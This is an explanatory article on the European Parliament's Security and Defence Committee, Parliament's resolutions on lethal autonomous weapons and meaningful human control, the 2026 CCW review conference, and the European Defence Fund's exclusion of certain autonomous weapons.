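# The European Parliament's Security and Defence Committee (SEDE) on military AI and autonomous weapons

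## What is SEDE, and what power does it have over weapons policy?

The Committee on Security and Defence (SEDE) handles the European Union's defence policy in the European Parliament. Its 43 members, all directly elected members of Parliament (MEPs), examine EU military missions, defence cooperation between governments, and the laws through which the EU pays for arms research and production. Since 2014 Parliament has repeatedly called for limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Other committees and the political groups wrote most of the best-known texts containing these calls. Neither SEDE nor Parliament as a whole can tell a European army which weapons to buy, but Parliament helps decide what EU defence money may pay for.

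### From subcommittee to full committee

Parliament created SEDE in 2004 as a subcommittee of its Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET). That July its members elected Karl von Wogau, a German Christian Democrat, as chair, according to Agence Europe's *ep/security/defence* (2004). Arnaud Danjean, Anna Fotyga and Nathalie Loiseau then each chaired it for five years, and Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a German liberal who had led the Bundestag's defence committee, took over in 2024. As a subcommittee, SEDE could question officials and prepare reports, but AFET voted on those reports and sent them to the plenary, the full assembly of MEPs.

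After the 2024 elections, SEDE looked unlikely to be upgraded from a subcommittee to a full committee. That July, Soler (2024) reported in *European Parliament subcommittee on security and defence unlikely to be promoted* that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the liberal Renew Europe group wanted the upgrade, but several sources saw no majority for it. Rasa Juknevičienė, an EPP member, argued that if the European Commission was to have a defence commissioner, Parliament needed a matching body. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) set conditions and considered the existing structure adequate. Witold Waszczykowski, of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), expected the upgrade to add another layer of bureaucracy and wanted national governments to keep control of deployments and procurement. The Left rejected the idea outright.

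By October the groups had agreed on an upgrade but not on its terms. Table.Media's *SEDE* (2024) reported that the new committee's powers were in dispute and that the change was delayed until the new year because MEPs wanted to concentrate on the incoming commissioners' hearings. The plenary approved the change on 18 December 2024 by 448 votes to 161, with 40 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendment of Annex VI*. It took effect on 20 January 2025, the first day of the next plenary session. IEU Monitoring (2025) reported that the members elected Strack-Zimmermann chair by acclamation a week later, along with four vice-chairs from the EPP, S&D and ECR. She still holds the post.

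SEDE's membership rose from 30 to 43. The EPP has eleven seats, S&D eight, and Renew, the ECR and the far-right Patriots for Europe five each. The remaining nine belong to smaller groups and unaffiliated members. SEDE can now adopt reports in its own name and take the lead on legislation. AFET adopted the 2024 edition of the annual report on the common security and defence policy (CSDP), the framework for joint EU missions and defence cooperation. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2026) noted that the report for 2025 was the first from SEDE as a full committee.

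The founding decision, the European Parliament's *Amendment of Annex VI* (2024), lists fifteen areas of responsibility for SEDE. They include defence research and development, oversight of the European Defence Agency, programmes for exclusively military use, arms exports, disarmament, and relations with NATO. The decision does not name artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons, but the entries on research and disarmament are broad enough to cover them. AFET kept the common foreign and security policy, which includes EU diplomacy at the United Nations. A report on an autonomous weapons treaty could therefore plausibly go to either committee.

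### The dispute over defence-industry laws

The decision did not settle which committee would handle the most valuable files. Science|Business' *MEPs to form new committees on defence and health* (2024) reported that Strack-Zimmermann had discussed taking over some procurement work from the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and military mobility from the transport committee. It was also unclear whether SEDE would influence Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, or its successor, for which the Commission was considering projects with both civilian and military uses.

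The main dispute was over the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), a proposed €1.5 billion scheme for joint procurement and weapons production. When SEDE first met as a full committee, neither ITRE nor AFET wanted to give up responsibility for that law, according to Table.Media's *EU Parliament* (2025). AFET and SEDE also reportedly disagreed over who could contribute to the defence white paper that Andrius Kubilius, the first EU commissioner for defence, was preparing. Strack-Zimmermann wanted her committee to act as political observer, budgetary actor and legislator, and she named EDIP explicitly.

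SEDE got half of what it wanted on EDIP, sharing the file with ITRE. Each committee had a lead negotiator: Raphaël Glucksmann (S&D, France) for SEDE and François-Xavier Bellamy (EPP, France) for ITRE. The two committees adopted a joint position by 70 votes to 46, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs push for a more ambitious European defence industry programme*. AFET had to settle for giving an opinion, which the lead committees consider but need not follow, according to the European Parliament's *European Defence Industry Programme and framework of measures* (2025).

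SEDE has since continued to share responsibility for defence laws with other committees. In June 2026, SEDE and ITRE adopted a joint report on AGILE, a one-year programme to help small companies bring new defence technologies to armed forces quickly. The European Parliament's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* lists one rapporteur from S&D and one from Renew. That same month, SEDE acted with the transport committee on a law to ease the movement of troops and equipment, as described in the European Parliament's *MEPs in favour of facilitating military mobility* (2026).

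### What Parliament can decide

Stuer's press release for Renew, *Liberals and Democrats take control of Security, Defence and democratic integrity*, describes the upgraded SEDE as a "full-fledged legislative body". That is accurate only where Parliament itself has legislative power. The EU's two main treaties, the Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), set the limits of that power, and a change to Parliament's internal rules cannot change them.

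National governments decide the EU's foreign and defence policy. Article 24(1) TEU excludes legislative acts from this field, so Parliament has no law to amend. Article 31(1) normally requires governments to decide unanimously in the Council, where national ministers meet. Article 31(2) allows majority votes in certain cases, but Article 31(4) bars them for decisions with military or defence implications, and Article 42(4) requires unanimity for the CSDP. A single government can therefore block a common EU policy on autonomous weapons by voting against it, however large the majority for it in Parliament. Under Article 4(2), national security also remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

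Parliament's role rests on Article 36 TEU, which requires the High Representative, the EU's foreign and security policy chief, to consult Parliament regularly on the main choices in that policy and ensure that its views are duly considered. MEPs debate the policy's progress twice a year. They may also put questions and make recommendations to the Council and the High Representative, but no government has to act on the recommendations.

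Laws that fund the defence industry follow a different procedure, because the treaties treat them largely as industrial or research policy. Article 173(3) TFEU lets the EU support the competitiveness of its industry through the ordinary legislative procedure (Article 294). The Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each take a position and usually negotiate a common text, and both must approve it. EDIP rests on Article 173(3) together with Articles 114(1), 212(2) and 322(1), and AGILE on Article 173(3) alone, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Parliament had the same power over the 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for joint defence research and development.

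MEPs can turn a demand about weapons into binding law by refusing to fund a project unless it meets a condition. The condition then applies to every company or laboratory that takes the money, but not to weapons that a government develops from its own budget. Parliament also does not vote on every EU defence fund. In 2025 the Council set up SAFE, a €150 billion programme of defence loans, under Article 122 TFEU, an emergency provision that gives MEPs no vote. Parliament challenged the use of Article 122 at the EU's Court of Justice.

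Strack-Zimmermann made much the same distinction after the December 2024 vote. She told Science|Business that heads of government and defence ministers made the decisions, while procurement and research were areas where Europeans could work together.

### How a report becomes Parliament's position

SEDE's output on military technology consists mostly of own-initiative reports, which a committee writes without any proposal for a law. The committee first needs authorisation from the Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups. An MEP from one group, called the rapporteur, then drafts the text, and the other groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate changes.

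The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) show that SEDE discussed drafts of two such reports on 13 October 2025. Thijs Reuten (S&D, Netherlands) had drafted the annual report on the CSDP, and Reinis Pozņaks (ECR, Latvia) one on drones and new systems of warfare. Members had until 16 October to propose amendments to Pozņaks's draft and until 23 October for Reuten's. The committee then voted on the amendments and on each report as a whole. It published Reuten's report on 12 December as a motion for a resolution, the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025).

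In January 2026 the European Parliament's plenary passed the resulting resolution, *Implementation of the common security and defence policy*, by 395 votes to 197, with 70 abstentions. The text then expressed the view of Parliament as a whole, not just the committee. The Commission replies to such resolutions in writing. A 2010 agreement between the two institutions gave it three months to do so and required it to report what it had done about each specific request, including those it had not been able to follow. The Council, which represents the national governments that hold most of the power over weapons, is not a party to that agreement.

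Political groups can also bypass the committees. After a plenary debate, each group may submit its own motion for a resolution. Several groups often merge theirs into a joint motion, which goes straight to a vote.

MEPs have other ways to apply pressure. They question commissioners, officials and outside experts at hearings, and a 2024 reform added "special scrutiny hearings" at which Parliament can question commissioners on a major political issue (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Committees also commission studies from Parliament's research departments. One on military AI and human rights, published in September 2026, proposed stronger EU oversight, according to *Κινδύνους για τα ανθρώπινα δικαιώματα από τη χρήση ΤΝ σε στρατιωτικά συστήματα* (Πιτσιλλούδης, 2026). Any MEP can send written questions to the Commission, the Council or the High Representative and receive a public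 answer.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

Parliament's 2018 resolution defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one without "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament speaks out against “killer robots”* gave the example of missiles that can select their own targets.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a real weapon close to that description. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The crew programs the search area and launches it. When its sensor detects the signal of an enemy air-defence radar, the Harpy dives at the radar without anyone approving that particular strike, so it is autonomous in the ordinary sense of the word.

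The same company's Harop can send video back to an operator, who picks the target and can call off the attack. Used that way, the weapon has a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must make or approve the decision before the system acts. A third arrangement, a human "on the loop", would let the weapon attack on its own while a person supervised and could intervene to stop it.

Meaningful human control is harder to define, because it concerns how much influence a person has. If it requires a human decision on every target, the Harpy does not meet the standard. One could argue, though, that a crew exercises enough control by choosing the place, the time and the type of radar, especially where no civilian equipment gives off a similar signal. Parliament's texts do not give a single definition. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial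 Intelligence*, the 2021 resolution tied meaningful control to people's ability to take responsibility for a system's use, and called for humans to be able to correct or disable the system. A person on the loop might satisfy that wording.

The Harop's operator could be in the loop and still control very little. If software marks a vehicle as hostile and gives him a few seconds to confirm, he may just agree. Küsters argued in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that time pressure, the tendency to trust a machine's output, opaque systems and inexperience can make human control an illusion. Poor testing makes this worse, because an operator cannot judge a recommendation well without knowing when the system tends to fail. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warned that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it. A rule that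 requires only a human in the loop is therefore easier to check than one that requires meaningful control, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper.

### Who wrote the main texts

Press reports often attribute all of these positions to "the European Parliament". That is correct once the plenary has voted, but other committees drafted the earlier texts, and SEDE started late. The 2021 text came from the Legal Affairs Committee, and its rapporteur, as Janes reported, was the French MEP Gilles Lebreton, who sat with the far-right Identity and Democracy group. A temporary committee on artificial intelligence wrote the 2022 report, which dealt mostly with civilian uses. Only the drones resolution of January 2026 began in SEDE, which adopted Pozņaks's draft before it went to plenary, according to the ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare*.

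| Plenary vote | Subject | Who wrote the text | Rapporteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Use of armed drones | Political groups (joint motion) | None |
| September 2018 | Autonomous weapon systems | Political groups (joint motion) | None |
| January 2021 | Military and civilian uses of AI | Legal Affairs Committee | Gilles Lebreton |
| May 2022 | AI in a digital age | Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age | Axel Voss (EPP, Germany) |
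| January 2026 | Drones and new systems of warfare | SEDE | Reinis Pozņaks |

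## What has Parliament demanded on autonomous weapons, and how have governments answered?

Parliament first asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in February 2014, in a single line of a resolution on armed drones. Most of the resolution concerned drone strikes on suspects outside declared war zones. MEPs asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes ..." (*Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, 2014).

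MEPs did not define human intervention. Remotely piloted drones stayed lawful, but Parliament wanted arms control agreements to cover them and wanted the Council to adopt a common EU position on their use.

Five groups signed the motion, from the EPP to the left-wing GUE/NGL. Arnaud Danjean, who then chaired SEDE, was among the EPP signatories. The text referred to a hearing on drones and human rights that SEDE had held with the Subcommittee on Human Rights in April 2013. The plenary passed the motion by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014).

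### The 2018 resolution

Parliament adopted a resolution devoted to autonomous weapons in September 2018. Greens/EFA (2018) said it had initiated both the debate and the text. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, lists seven separate motions from the political groups. Six groups then agreed on a joint version: the EPP, S&D, the liberal ALDE, the Greens, GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. It passed by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*.

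MEPs made two main demands. They wanted the EU's governments to adopt a common position before the November 2018 meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. The position had to ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). They also wanted governments to start negotiating a legally binding treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In addition, MEPs sought to keep EU defence money out of such weapons.

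The EPP had wanted a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons than the one in the joint text. Its own draft, the *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons designed to change their own logic, disregard their original task and alter their rules of engagement without human involvement. Armies would seem to have little reason to buy such a weapon. Even the Harpy would not count as autonomous, because it keeps to its programmed task. The draft considered control "meaningful" if an operator could change the weapon's task or call off an attack to comply with the laws of war.

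The EPP's draft asked for a common position but not a ban. In the joint text, the group accepted the wider definition and the call for a treaty.

Parliament also stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons, which is true only if automatic defences do not count. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, for example, can detect and fire at an incoming missile without an operator choosing the target. The EPP's draft dealt with this by exempting weapons designed to defend against missiles, munitions and aircraft, but it required a human decision before an attack on an aircraft with people on board.

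### The 2021 resolution

The January 2021 resolution covered military AI and the state's civilian uses of AI. MEPs used it to repeat their calls for a ban and for a common position, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. The requirement that a person be able to correct or disable a system applied to both military and civilian AI.

Gilles Lebreton's committee report set a stricter rule for weapons. A human exercising "meaningful control and judgement" must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action, according to the passage Janes quoted. The report also called for a ban on giving autonomous weapons human features, so that people would not mistake them for humans.

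Yet the 2021 resolution also allowed lethal autonomous weapons as a "last resort", and considered them lawful only under strict human control. This conflicts with the 2018 definition, which excludes weapons under meaningful human control. MEPs were probably using one term for two kinds of weapon. They wanted to ban those that attack without meaningful human control, and to let armies keep those with autonomous functions that remain under human control.

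The changes in wording affect which weapons are covered. The 2014 ban might not apply to the Harpy, because its crew arguably intervenes by launching it. The 2018 ban probably would, because the Harpy itself picks which radar to attack. The Harpy would also break the 2021 report's rule on target selection, as would a system with a human "on the loop", who can stop an attack but does not choose the target.

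All three bans also concern what a weapon can do. The 2014 text used the verb "enable". The 2018 text, as quoted in the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), referred to systems "enabling strikes" without meaningful human control, and the 2021 text covered systems "capable of attack" without it. Read literally, the bans would outlaw a weapon with a fully autonomous mode even if the army that owned it always kept an operator in the loop.

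### Why support fell in 2021

Parliament passed the 2021 resolution by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Turnout was almost the same as in 2018 (690 MEPs compared with 686), but the share in favour fell from 82% to 53%. Abstentions also fell, so the drop in support came entirely from a rise in votes against.

This does not mean that MEPs had turned against a ban, because the long text they were voting on also covered facial recognition, social scoring, judges' use of AI, patient data and self-driving vehicles. Parltrack records separate votes on several paragraphs, but MEPs who still disliked one part could reject the whole text. In 2018, by contrast, six groups had negotiated and signed a short text on a single subject before the vote.

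The resolution may also have lost votes because of its rapporteur. Lebreton belonged to France's far-right National Rally (RN) and announced the result as the adoption of "the RN report", according to *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Other groups often try to deny the far right a success, whatever the subject. Parliament's membership had also changed through the 2019 election and the departure of British MEPs. The overall totals cannot show how much each factor mattered.

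A vote on a broad AI text is evidently a poor measure of what a group thinks about autonomous weapons. In May 2022, Parliament voted on the report of its special committee on AI (AIDA), which was mainly about Europe's lag behind the United States and China and its ambition to set global standards for AI. The resolution passed by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*. All 155 EPP members who voted supported it, as did almost everyone in S&D, Renew and the Greens, while nearly all of the ECR abstained. The Left (formerly GUE/NGL) had co-sponsored the bans of 2014 and 2018, but none of its members voted for the resolution and 26 voted against.

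### The case for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban argue first that if a weapon chooses its own target and kills the wrong person, it may be unclear who should answer for the death, and nobody can punish a machine. In its 2018 resolution, Parliament stressed that humans remain accountable for decisions over life and death. MEPs also worried about an arms race and about accidents, since badly written code or a cyber-attack could make a weapon malfunction.

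The EPP's 2018 draft raised the main military objection, that with "too many self-imposed restrictions" Europe could lose its technological edge if other powers did not follow similar rules. This is a strong argument against Europe giving up the weapons alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also binds its rivals. How much weaker depends largely on whether Russia, China and the United States would sign and comply.

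MEPs in AFET argued over the same point in June 2020, while preparing the committee's opinion on Lebreton's report. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)* shows that Wallace, an Irish left-wing MEP, proposed banning all military use of AI. Another amendment included a call for Russia and the United States to stop designing and producing lethal autonomous weapons. A third included a warning that authoritarian states would not follow the EU's approach and would seek military superiority through AI.

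Human control can also make a weapon more dangerous. The article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out that the person releasing a weapon may be thousands of miles from the target. Requiring that person to watch the weapon until impact and abort if something goes wrong could give them a task at which people often fail, with deadly results. This objection is strongest when decisions must be made within seconds, as in missile defence. It is a weaker argument for letting a machine choose which people to attack when a person has time to decide.

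Some governments consider new law unnecessary because the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. They do not specify how much of the decision a person must make, as a treaty would. Critics reply that "meaningful human control" does not specify this either until someone defines the phrase, and Parliament's shifting definitions lend them some support.

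### What campaigners contributed

Much of Parliament's vocabulary on autonomous weapons came from outside organisations. Article 36, a British NGO, had campaigned for "meaningful human control" since 2013, and Parliament later adopted the phrase. In 2014, an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Parliament's 2018 resolution used the same term and two of those functions, though MEPs could have picked up the term from UN discussions, where it was common by then.

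The resolution's citations are firmer evidence. CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018) quoted its references to a 2015 open letter from more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and a 2017 letter from 116 founders of technology companies. MEPs also cited a pledge by 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals not to develop or use such weapons. According to the University of Pretoria (2018), research by its law professor Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, was among the main sources. These references show that MEPs knew of this material, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

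There is less evidence about the role of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, and PAX, the Dutch peace organisation that helped to found it. Both lobbied for a ban, and PAX published a report on European governments' views, but most of what they published about the resolutions came after the votes. Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament resolution a first* predicted that the 2014 resolution would probably influence national policy, and PAX called the 2018 vote an important signal. Neither statement is evidence that the campaign shaped the resolutions or that governments acted on them.

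### How governments answered

Federica Mogherini, then High Representative, answered MEPs in the debate on 11 September 2018, the day before the vote. She told them that the subject might sound like science fiction but was not (The Japan Times, 2018). The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, set out her position in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*. She held that international law applies to all weapons, and that humans must decide on the use of lethal force and remain accountable for it. She considered the CCW the right place to discuss regulation and said any measures should not harm civilian AI research.

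The EEAS presented the resolution as reflecting this position. The two agreed on human control, but Parliament had also asked for a binding prohibition, which the four points did not include. Mogherini promised to raise the subject with EU defence ministers and to keep consulting a panel of technology experts.

EU diplomats had been making joint statements on autonomous weapons since 2013. EEAS's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) records one made at the CCW two weeks before the debate, on behalf of the Union and all its member states, and EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) records another to the same group. Such statements can contain only what every government accepts. The common position Parliament wanted would have gone further by committing all member states to the same policy on human control.

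Parliament was still asking for that common position in January 2021, more than two years after its deadline, and the Council does not appear to have adopted one since. MEPs had similarly called several times for a common EU position on drones after their 2014 resolution, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) noted. They also send the Council recommendations before the annual session of the UN General Assembly, and the EPP's 2018 draft cited the July 2016 recommendation among Parliament's earlier positions.

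In 2018, the governments disagreed too much to adopt a common position. Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018) reported that Austria wanted to negotiate a binding treaty, while the Netherlands opposed new law and thought that good programming before deployment could provide enough human control. Italy wanted to study the potential benefits of autonomy and considered existing rules adequate. France and Germany proposed a non-binding political declaration, which Germany saw as a step towards new law and France saw as the end of the process.

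### National parliaments

National parliaments have also had trouble moving their governments. By September 2018, Belgian parliamentarians had called on their government to pursue a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and it had ignored them. By 2026, Belgium had joined the countries pressing for a treaty. Its parliament may have contributed to the change, but the sequence alone does not prove it.

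In 2018, when Britain was still in the EU, a British parliamentary committee on AI recommended that the government review its definition of autonomous weapons, which differed markedly from other countries' definitions. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had "no plans to change the definition", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. The committee did at least get a direct answer from the ministry responsible. A national parliament can usually also threaten to bring down its government, whereas the European Parliament cannot dismiss the Council.

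### The 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations grew over the following years. In September 2025, 42 states told the CCW's expert group that they were ready to negotiate from its draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described that report as heavily watered down.

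The decision then fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were in a group of seven countries that wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relayed Guardian reporting. France and Germany took more cautious positions, which Stanciuc describes in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026).

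| Government | Position in 2018 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a binding treaty | Binding treaty within a year |
| Belgium | Not actively pursuing a treaty | Binding treaty within a year |
| Ireland | "Premature" to negotiate new law | Binding treaty within a year |
| France | Political declaration as the end goal | Document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Political declaration as an interim step | "International instrument" rather than a binding protocol |

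Ireland and Belgium had therefore moved further than France and Germany towards what Parliament asked for in 2018. EU governments still disagreed on whether new rules should be legally binding.

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the EU, and delegates had to continue informally. The EU's member states still had their own seats, but the Union could not speak with the single voice Parliament wanted. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

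A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold followed the text as it weakened overnight. The protocol first became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", then an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected the words "prohibitions", "restrictions" and "negotiate". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, delegates had dropped the first two and replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate".

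In the final decision, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under the laws of war, but did not settle whether it would be binding. An expert group will report in 2028, and Russia or the United States can veto the result.

Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not need Russia's consent, but EU governments would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had not. The EPP raised this difficulty in 2018.

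## Which limits on autonomous weapons has Parliament written into EU law?

Parliament's main legal achievement on autonomous weapons is a rule in EU law that, since 2021, has barred the European Defence Fund (EDF) from paying to develop certain autonomous weapons that attack people. In *The European Defence Fund* (2024), Anna Turek called this the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Turek, a data protection lawyer at Parliament, wrote the paper in a personal capacity for Article 36, the NGO that had promoted "meaningful human control".

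### How the exclusion came about

The EU's main research programme had paid only for civilian work. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research, which ran from 2017 to 2019 with €90 million, tested whether the EU could fund military research as well. A second pilot, the European Defence Industrial Development Programme, had €500 million for 2019 and 2020 to support the development of new equipment.

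MEPs now had to consider whether EU money could fund autonomous weapons. The second pilot's regulation excluded products that international law prohibits, but this did not cover autonomous weapons because no treaty prohibited them.

The Commission took much the same approach when it proposed the EDF in June 2018. It mentioned autonomy only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but does not itself create obligations. According to Turek, the recital concerned products "specifically designed to carry out lethal strikes without any human control" over the decision to attack. Their eligibility for EDF funding would depend on developments in international law. Governments at the CCW have not agreed on a ban, so the Commission's wording could still have allowed the EDF to fund such weapons.

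Parliament wanted the exclusion in the binding articles. Its first amendment excluded lethal autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets". MEPs had used almost the same words in their September 2018 resolution. ITRE led on the file, with Zdzisław Krasnodębski (ECR, Poland) as rapporteur, while SEDE was still a subcommittee of AFET.

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in February 2019 and settled the remaining budget questions in December 2020. The explicit exclusion survived, but it now applied only to strikes against humans and to weapons without even the "possibility" of meaningful control, with an exception for defensive systems. Turek traces these changes without attributing them to either institution. Governments had an interest in a narrower rule because their armies would use the weapons, but some MEPs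 may have wanted one too, since the EPP had argued for a much narrower definition in 2018.

All 27 governments voted for the regulation in the Council. Turek sees this as significant because some of them had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks, and some had called special rules on weapons that target people unnecessary or unworkable. Those governments would now find it harder to argue that the term is too vague for a legal text. The vote is weaker evidence that they would accept a treaty, because they were approving a multi-billion-euro fund of which this clause was a small part, and they remained free to develop the same weapons with their own money.

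### What the exclusion covers

Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) contains two separate exclusions from funding. The first covers products and technologies, such as chemical weapons, whose use, development or production is prohibited by "applicable international law". The second covers projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons for strikes on people, if the design rules out "meaningful human control" over which target the weapon selects and whether it attacks.

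The first rule could come to cover more weapons without any change to the regulation. A recital reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* still makes eligibility subject to developments in international law. If all EU governments joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons, the EDF could no longer fund whatever that treaty prohibited. If only some joined, lawyers could disagree about whether the treaty was "applicable" to a project involving companies from several countries.

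The second rule depends on several conditions, most of which the regulation leaves undefined:

- **Development of a weapon.** The project must be for the development of a lethal autonomous weapon. Article 10 applies to both research and development grants, but a project on target-recognition software might fall outside the rule if the applicants had no particular weapon in mind. An army could still put the software into one later.
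- **Lethal and autonomous.** Article 2 of the regulation defines 24 terms, including "disruptive technology for defence", but not "lethal autonomous weapon".
- **No possibility of meaningful control.** The rule concerns what the design allows. A weapon that an operator can control in one mode arguably passes, even if it also has a mode in which it attacks alone. Parliament's resolutions, read literally, would ban the same weapon.
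- **Selection and engagement.** The control must extend to choosing the target as well as attacking it. The Commission's recital had mentioned only the decision to engage.
- **Strikes against humans.** A weapon that attacks only equipment appears to fall outside the rule. The regulation does not settle what happens when there are people inside the equipment.

Even a weapon that meets all these conditions may fall under the exception for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The exception plainly covers a gun like the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper, which must shoot down a missile within seconds. But the regulation lacks the safeguard for crewed aircraft that the EPP proposed in 2018, and it does not define "countermeasure". A company could try to call an automatic gun guarding a military base a countermeasure, although the word more naturally means a response to an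 attack already under way.

Amendments to the regulation in 2024 and 2025 left the exclusion in place. In September 2026, MEPs adopted the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a further package of defence laws that simplifies how the fund works. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026) mentions less administration and more support for small companies, but does not mention any change to the exclusion.

### Three versions of one weapon

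Suppose a group of companies applies to the EDF for money to develop a loitering munition that would circle over a battlefield, use AI to recognise targets and dive at them.

In the first version, the munition searches for soldiers and sends video to an operator, who must approve each strike. The EDF could probably fund this version. The operator would need enough time and information to judge the target, but applicants would only have to show that the design allows such control, not that every army would use it well.

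In the second version, the software picks a soldier and starts the attack, and the operator can only abort, which gives him some control over the engagement but none over the initial selection. Under a strict reading, the weapon would therefore be excluded. The companies could reply that a person who can reject any target controls selection, provided that he sees the target early enough. The regulation supports either reading, so the outcome would depend on the Commission and its experts.

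The third version attacks only military vehicles, with no operator involved after launch. On a literal reading it is eligible, because it does not select people as targets. But a tank usually has a crew, and a missile that destroys the tank will probably kill them, so one could argue that this is a strike against humans in the ordinary sense. Turek connects the wording to concerns about "anti-personnel" weapons, whose sensors look for people, which favours the literal reading.

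| Version | Parliament's first amendment | Regulation as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike on soldiers | Eligible if the control is meaningful | Eligible if the design makes meaningful control possible |
| A person can only abort a strike on soldiers | Probably excluded | Open to dispute |
| The weapon attacks vehicles on its own | Excluded | Probably eligible |

Limiting the exclusion to strikes against humans therefore removed a large class of weapons from it. The Harpy, which attacks radars, would probably also be eligible, although it arguably meets Parliament's 2018 definition of an autonomous weapon.

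### The ethics review

A project outside the exclusion must still pass an ethics review under Article 7 of the regulation. This review is the fund's main safeguard against a weapon like the third version.

The applicants begin by assessing their own project. They answer general questions about matters such as personal data, environmental damage and AI, and those using AI then follow more detailed Commission guidelines. The guidelines, which Turek summarises, set out six principles:

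- human agency and oversight
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- fairness
- social and environmental well-being
- accountability

Applicants must state which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the system will support human decisions, they must explain "how humans will maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process. They must also explain how the people affected will learn that AI is involved, which is a requirement better suited to civilian systems than to missiles.

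The Commission screens the self-assessments for serious ethical issues with the help of independent experts, and may order a fuller assessment of projects that raise such issues. Both steps take place before the funding agreement is signed. Article 7 requires the experts to have varied backgrounds, including recognised expertise in defence ethics, and to come from as many member states as possible.

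The Commission can then let the project proceed, write conditions for sensitive activities into the funding agreement, or refuse the money. It must refuse if it considers a proposal ethically unacceptable, but the regulation does not define "ethically unacceptable". The detailed questions on AI are in guidelines rather than in the law, and the Commission could rewrite those guidelines without asking Parliament.

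The public may learn little about individual decisions, because Article 7 does not require the Commission to publish each assessment or identify the projects it has changed or refused. It does require the Commission to make its procedures "as transparent as possible" and to cover them in an interim evaluation of the fund. Turek recommended that EDF officials explain to international negotiators how they apply the test of meaningful human control. That would help MEPs too, because the regulation does not specify how to interpret the test, and the second munition could pass or fail depending on the interpretation.

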